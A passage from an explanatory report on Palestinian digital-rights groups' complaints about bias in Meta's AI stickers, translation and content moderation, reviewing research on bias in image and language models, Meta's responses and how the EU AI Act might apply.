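*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that two other image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, drew Middle Eastern people for more than 90 percent of prompts about terrorists. This supports the general claim that image models learn to connect Arabs with political violence. It doesn't show how often the same models would put a weapon in a picture of an ordinary Palestinian, which is the reverse question and the relevant one for the stickers.

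Researchers have studied language models more closely. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) ran a text experiment close to a substitution test for the sticker case. They asked five models, including Meta's Llama 3.3, to complete a short description of a Palestinian or an Israeli whom the writer had just met. The models gave 3,200 responses, filling in details such as job, social class and appearance. Llama made every Palestinian child lower-class and every Israeli child middle-class. Palestinian children were most often some kind of vendor, while Israeli children were most often students. When Aizaz and Nguyen told the models to avoid harmful assumptions, the poorer jobs remained common for Palestinians in prompts that mentioned the war.

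These differences are large, but they concern poverty more than violence. In the prompts about the war, Llama made nearly all the Palestinians female and nearly all the Israelis male, which Aizaz and Nguyen interpret as casting Palestinians as vulnerable civilians and Israelis as fighters. That portrayal is almost the opposite of the image of the armed Palestinian boy. The study is also limited because its prompts were all in English and asked for a job even when the person was a child. The war has forced many Palestinian children out of school and into work, and a model can reflect these conditions while still applying them to every individual.

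The evidence on whether language models favour one side in the conflict is less clear. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of invented violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how differently they treated the two countries. Israel and Palestine averaged 4.85, the third-highest score among the 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension, after China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine. The lowest was 2.89, for Ethiopia and Eritrea.

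But the unequal treatment had no reliable direction. Of the 259 comparisons involving Israel and Palestine, 102 favoured Israel, 75 favoured Palestine and 82 favoured neither. When Abboud and colleagues asked the judging model about direction in a separate prompt, the overall lean reversed. They tested only in English and included none of Meta's models. They also found that rewording the first sentence of a prompt changed the answers considerably, even when the countries stayed the same. Anyone running a substitution test on Meta's tools would need to measure this variation first, or they could mistake it for bias.

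King, Abbas and Jegić (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, reached a firmer conclusion about ChatGPT. They counted terms and analysed the content of its answers about Palestine in English and Arabic, and found anti-Palestinian bias in both languages. They point to biased wording and to omissions, including Palestinians' refugee status and right of return. Omissions are hard to score neutrally because researchers must first decide what a complete answer would contain, and people on different sides of this conflict would decide differently. The study also concerns another company's chatbot, so it supports 7amleh's general view of AI more than its explanation of Meta's two failures.

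*Generating Hate*, a 2025 report from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found bias in the other direction. Researchers asked four leading models to agree or disagree with 86 statements about Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories, and collected 34,400 responses. Llama had the worst average score. The most convincing evidence came from two statements that differed only in whom they blamed for the 11 September attacks, the US government or "the Jews". All four models rejected the claim about the government, but three, including Llama, did noticeably worse on the claim about Jews.

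Other parts of the ADL study are weaker. The researchers asked for "the most likely answer" as a single letter, so a model might have been predicting what people would say. Some statements about Israel and the war are politically disputed, so treating disagreement with the ADL's preferred answer as bias takes a side. Llama gave no usable answer 26 percent of the time, and the averages exclude those cases. The ADL calls the study exploratory.

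The ADL's results are compatible with 7amleh's complaint, because a model that learns from the web can absorb hostility towards both Jews and Palestinians, and may reproduce one or the other depending on the prompt. The results make it harder to claim that AI models favour Israel across the board, but the coalition's explanation of the two incidents doesn't depend on that claim. The ADL could not say whether Llama's training data or its safeguards were to blame. It recommended careful attention to training data and rigorous testing before release, in partnership with civil society, which is close to the remedy Meta's Palestinian critics propose.

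### Meta's answer that all such systems err

Meta's reply that all generative systems make mistakes would fully explain the stickers only if the mistakes were random. If the generator had added a gun to 5 percent of images regardless of the prompt, and each prompt produced four images, the chance of at least one gun for each of the three Palestinian prompts and none for the two Israeli ones would be about 0.4 percent. The real odds were probably less extreme, because users tried many prompts and reported the most striking results, but random error remains a poor explanation. Research on other subjects also finds patterns in AI errors. Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, report that ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions.

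Meta may have meant more specifically that every system trained on material from the web will pick up some of the web's prejudices, which Feteih thought the industry widely accepted. If so, Meta conceded much of what the coalition said about training data, and they disagreed mainly about what a company should do before release. Feteih argued that Meta should withdraw such features until it could ensure fair results. Meta chose to keep the stickers available and improve them as users sent feedback, which left the people depicted to find the faults. When the dollar signs appeared in 2024, Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but again explained that "any generative AI system" may return inappropriate responses.

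## What 7amleh has asked for since, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of the two incidents, 7amleh published proposals on datasets and EU law, and joined other groups in asking Meta whether it had investigated the incidents. Meta met with the groups and answered several letters, but it did not explain either output in any of its known replies. By 2026, 7amleh's main requests to Meta were again about moderation.

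### Kawash's paper and image trials

In February 2024, 7amleh published *Impacts of AI Technologies on Palestinian Lives and Narratives*, a position paper by Ameera Kawash, a Palestinian-Iraqi-American artist and researcher. Kawash had written about anti-Palestinian bias in image generators for +972 Magazine in April 2023, before the sticker controversy. Her paper covers AI in content creation, moderation, surveillance and warfare. Like the coalition in November 2023, she traces the stereotypes in generated content to the data. According to 7amleh's summary (2024), her recommendations include awareness campaigns, pressure for transparent datasets, and new AI tools to counter harmful narratives.

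Kawash described her own tests that August in an interview with Della Ratta (2024), *What does decolonising AI really mean?* Simple prompts such as "Palestinian child in a city" and "Palestinian woman walking" often produced images of devastation. The child, for example, was running from a collapsing building in a ruined city, with no sign of who had destroyed it.

Kawash objects that the generator turns one situation into the standard picture of Palestinian life. Much of Gaza lay in ruins by then, so the model may have been reflecting real photographs, but the prompts mentioned neither Gaza nor war. Her trials don't show how common such pictures are. She did not name the generator, count the images or try the same prompt with another nationality.

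Even so, they point to a second stereotype that the sticker case could obscure. WhatsApp's stickers showed Palestinians with guns, while Kawash's generator showed them as victims. Filtering out weapons would fix only the first stereotype.

Kawash proposes starting small. Universities and cultural centres would help build carefully chosen datasets, with consent, and train customised models on them without collecting material from across the web. She concedes that "this approach is not scalable" and that decolonising AI may be unworkable. She adds that building even a fairly collected dataset means turning people and places into labels and categories, which can reproduce the same harm.

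Meta could not build a general image generator from such collections alone. But developers often adjust a large model after its main training with a few thousand chosen pictures, and a collection of that size could change what the model generates for "Palestinian child". Testers could also compare the model's images with those in the collection. Kawash did not propose either use, and both would require Meta's cooperation.

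### The EU AI Act

AI was the theme of 7amleh's Palestine Digital Activism Forum in 2024. In July of that year, 7amleh (2024) published Abrougui's paper *The European Union’s AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights*, which is mostly about surveillance, border control and the export of European technology to Israel. The paper also cites the WhatsApp stickers as an example of bias in generative AI and considers whether the Act would help.

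The Act's rules on the quality of training data apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or asylum decisions. Sticker generators and translation buttons are not classed as high-risk. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Llama 2, the language model behind the stickers, fits that description, but a model that only translates probably does not. The Instagram translation error might therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

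The most relevant duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers could run substitution tests to comply, but the Act doesn't specifically require them, and a regulator might not regard a stereotype in a cartoon as a systemic risk.

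Size is another obstacle, because the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the pieces of text it was trained on, and then by six. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion pieces of text, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their number of users. Unless it had done so, the model used for the stickers in 2023 would not have been subject to these duties.

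Two other duties cover more models but would do less about bias. Generated images must carry a machine-readable mark, which identifies them as artificial but does not make them less biased. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. This duty comes closest to 7amleh's demand for open datasets, though Abrougui does not discuss it. The summary might list the main sources, but it would not show which captions or sentences had linked Palestinians with guns.

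Abrougui doubts that the Act will protect Palestinians outside Europe. The Act binds foreign companies such as Meta when they offer a model in the EU, but they can apply different standards elsewhere. Abrougui expects large companies to be able to afford this, while smaller ones may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The required risk assessment also concerns risks "at Union level". Palestinians could still benefit indirectly, since a company that retrains a model for Europe may use the same model elsewhere, but they would not benefit if the company only added a filter for European users.

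The paper therefore asks companies to apply the Act's transparency and risk measures worldwide, and to assess how their general-purpose models contribute to anti-Palestinian bias. This request improves on the coalition's 2023 demand for an audit of moderation datasets because it covers generative models and the harm they do, whatever the cause.

### Questions put to Meta

7amleh also pursued the two incidents through Stop Silencing Palestine, an international campaign. In late 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, joined 17 other organisations in issuing the campaign's updated demands. In *Our Letter and Meta's Response*, the campaign asked Meta to disclose which automated tools and datasets it used to moderate or translate content about Palestine, and the error rates of its classifiers. It also demanded investigations into errors that had led to Palestinians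 "being labeled as terrorists on Instagram and WhatsApp", although that description fits only the Instagram incident.

Campaign members met Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, on 22 February 2024, according to SMEX's *Palestinian and global digital rights groups bring top Meta executive* (2024). They followed up on 14 March with written questions, published in Access Now's *Open Letter to Meta Regarding its Response and Actions* (2024). In one, they asked whether Meta had investigated the incidents of "algorithmic anti-Palestinian bias" on Instagram and WhatsApp, and what it had done to prevent more of them. This was the most direct question 7amleh and its allies are known to have asked Meta about the two cases.

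Meta replied in writing, and on 30 April the campaign complained in 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024) that the reply described Meta's approach to AI and automation only "in generic terms". The statement criticises Meta for not answering a question about the effects of its moderation on the conflict, but does not mention the question about the two incidents. Meta probably gave no substantial answer to that question, since the campaign would have had good reason to report the results of an investigation.

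Others had little more success. Meta's January 2024 reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren did not include the information she had requested, according to a follow-up letter from her office (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Meta did disclose that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content in the nine days after the Hamas attack, but it did not give separate figures for the two languages. In the follow-up letter, Warren's office mentioned the complaint about mistranslation, then asked in detail about removals, appeals and thresholds.

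UN human rights experts wrote to Meta in April 2024. In reply, Meta's human rights director described the company's crisis measures and classifiers, and acknowledged that temporary measures could limit "harmless or even helpful content" (Sissons, 2024, *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*). The published extracts from the reply contain nothing about translation or stickers.

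Meta's yearly updates on the BSR recommendations were unlikely to cover the stickers. The BSR review predated the sticker generator, and Meta said in a footnote to its final update that its commitments do not apply to WhatsApp unless it says they do.

In October 2024, 7amleh and 11 other organisations wrote to Clegg again, in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024). They asked for regular human rights assessments, data on the accuracy of the Hebrew classifier and a role for civil society in designing policy. Their main requests no longer covered the two incidents, and they did not repeat the question about Instagram and WhatsApp.

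### The 2026 study of moderation

7amleh's largest recent project is *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), a study with Utrecht University published in June 2026. It analysed 3,520 cases from Facebook and Instagram between January 2021 and December 2025. The study is about moderation and did not test translation or image generation, so it is not evidence about the faults in either.

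Users had submitted the cases to 7amleh's 7or database because they believed Meta had wrongly removed their posts or restricted their accounts. Researchers sorted the cases by the policy involved, the penalty and Meta's response, then examined selected cases more closely. They could see both the penalty and the post that led to it in only 620 cases, or 17.6 percent. In most of the others, they could not judge for themselves whether the post had broken the rules.

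The totals, like 7amleh's earlier counts, include only people who chose to report a case, and the study has no comparison group of Israeli or other users. Cristiano acknowledges that it cannot show whether Meta was more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. Yet the summary describes the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians from Meta's platforms. The data do not support "intentional", because a pattern of penalties does not show why Meta imposed them.

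The researchers could identify the relevant policy in 1,144 cases. Of these, 654 fell under Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and individuals, including 128 of the 180 cases involving journalists. The researchers inferred many of the policies themselves, and 1,091 cases came without a screenshot, so some of those users may have received a reason that the researchers never saw. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, therefore overstated the finding by reporting that Meta had cited a rule in only a third of the 3,520 cases.

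The evidence about appeals is stronger, as it was for the posts restored in 2021. 7amleh belongs to Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which gives selected organisations a direct channel for urgent cases. It submitted 2,828 appeals over the five years. Meta did not respond to 1,355 of them, nearly half, and reversed its decision in 926, usually without a clear explanation.

Meta admitted to wrongly removing content in 14 cases from before 7 October 2023 and 248 from after. Cristiano concludes that moderation became less accurate. This is plausible because Meta had lowered its thresholds in October 2023, but some of the rise could also come from Meta becoming more willing to admit mistakes.

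In a statement quoted by Kishtwari, Nashif said the problems "are not limited to isolated incidents of censorship" and reflected "deeper structural bias and racism within Meta's moderation systems". 7amleh had made a similar argument about the translation and the stickers in 2023. It has collected thousands of moderation cases, much more material than it had on Meta's AI features. Kishtwari asked Meta for comment and did not report a reply.

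After the study, 7amleh called for a human rights audit of moderation, changes to the dangerous organisations policy and better moderation of Arabic, according to Arria (2026) in *Power & Pushback*. It also asked for more protection for journalism and clearer explanations of Meta's decisions. None of these requests concerned generative AI or translation.

7amleh has also tried to pressure Meta by bringing Palestinian voices to its shareholders, according to its review of the first half of 2026 (7amleh, 2026). In May it held its first meeting on using lawsuits against technology companies. It also published a book, *Digital Domination*, and launched an AI tool that analyses online discussion in Arabic and Hebrew. The tool resembles Kawash's proposal for AI that counters harmful narratives, but it does not test what Meta's models generate.

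A campaign about Microsoft's maps had a clearer result. In April 2026, 7amleh reported that the company had added accurate place names in the occupied West Bank and removed several misleading Israeli labels. Map labels are easier to correct than a model's associations because a company can change each label without retraining a model.

### The demands of November 2023

The Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition made six main demands of Meta in November 2023. Meta has not fully met most of them, though it is not known to have formally refused any.

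| Demand | What Meta did or said | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all datasets used to train moderation AI | No known reply | Unanswered |
| Investigate the incidents involving its AI models and disclose the datasets | No known findings or disclosure | Unanswered |
| Publish thresholds and moderation criteria | Confirmed that it had lowered thresholds and that they may vary by language | Partly met; no full list of thresholds |
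| Stop restricting Palestinian users' reach | Said it had lifted most temporary measures | Disputed |
| Make exceptions for newsworthy posts | Allowed more political discussion of listed groups; granted "very limited exceptions" for the war | Partly met |
| Fully activate the Hebrew classifiers | Said it had launched a hostile speech classifier | Unclear; no accuracy figures |

Meta's most concrete changes concern newsworthy posts. In its 2024 update, Meta reported that it had replaced its ban on "praise" of listed groups with a narrower ban on "glorification", and had allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and human rights. In July 2024 it also stopped treating every use of the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", for a listed person as praise. Cristiano found far fewer complaints involving the word after that. But he argues that Meta had widened the dangerous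 organisations policy in December 2023, so not all of its rule changes were what the coalition wanted.

The campaign said Meta had given no clear evidence that it had lifted the temporary measures affecting reach. Cristiano counted 56 complaints of "shadowbanning", or hidden limits on a post's audience, after 7 October 2023, compared with two before. Users can rarely confirm such limits, so the figures are better evidence of growing suspicion than of what Meta was doing.

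Meta has not published a test of its translation or image tools for bias against Palestinians. The closest thing in its BSR updates was a method called Race Data Measurement. In 2024 Meta said it had tested whether the method could measure how people's experience of its products differs by race and ethnicity, and that it was exploring further options. It reported no results from the test. This was part of Meta's work on tracking hate speech by target, which it dropped in 2025, citing limited resources and other priorities.
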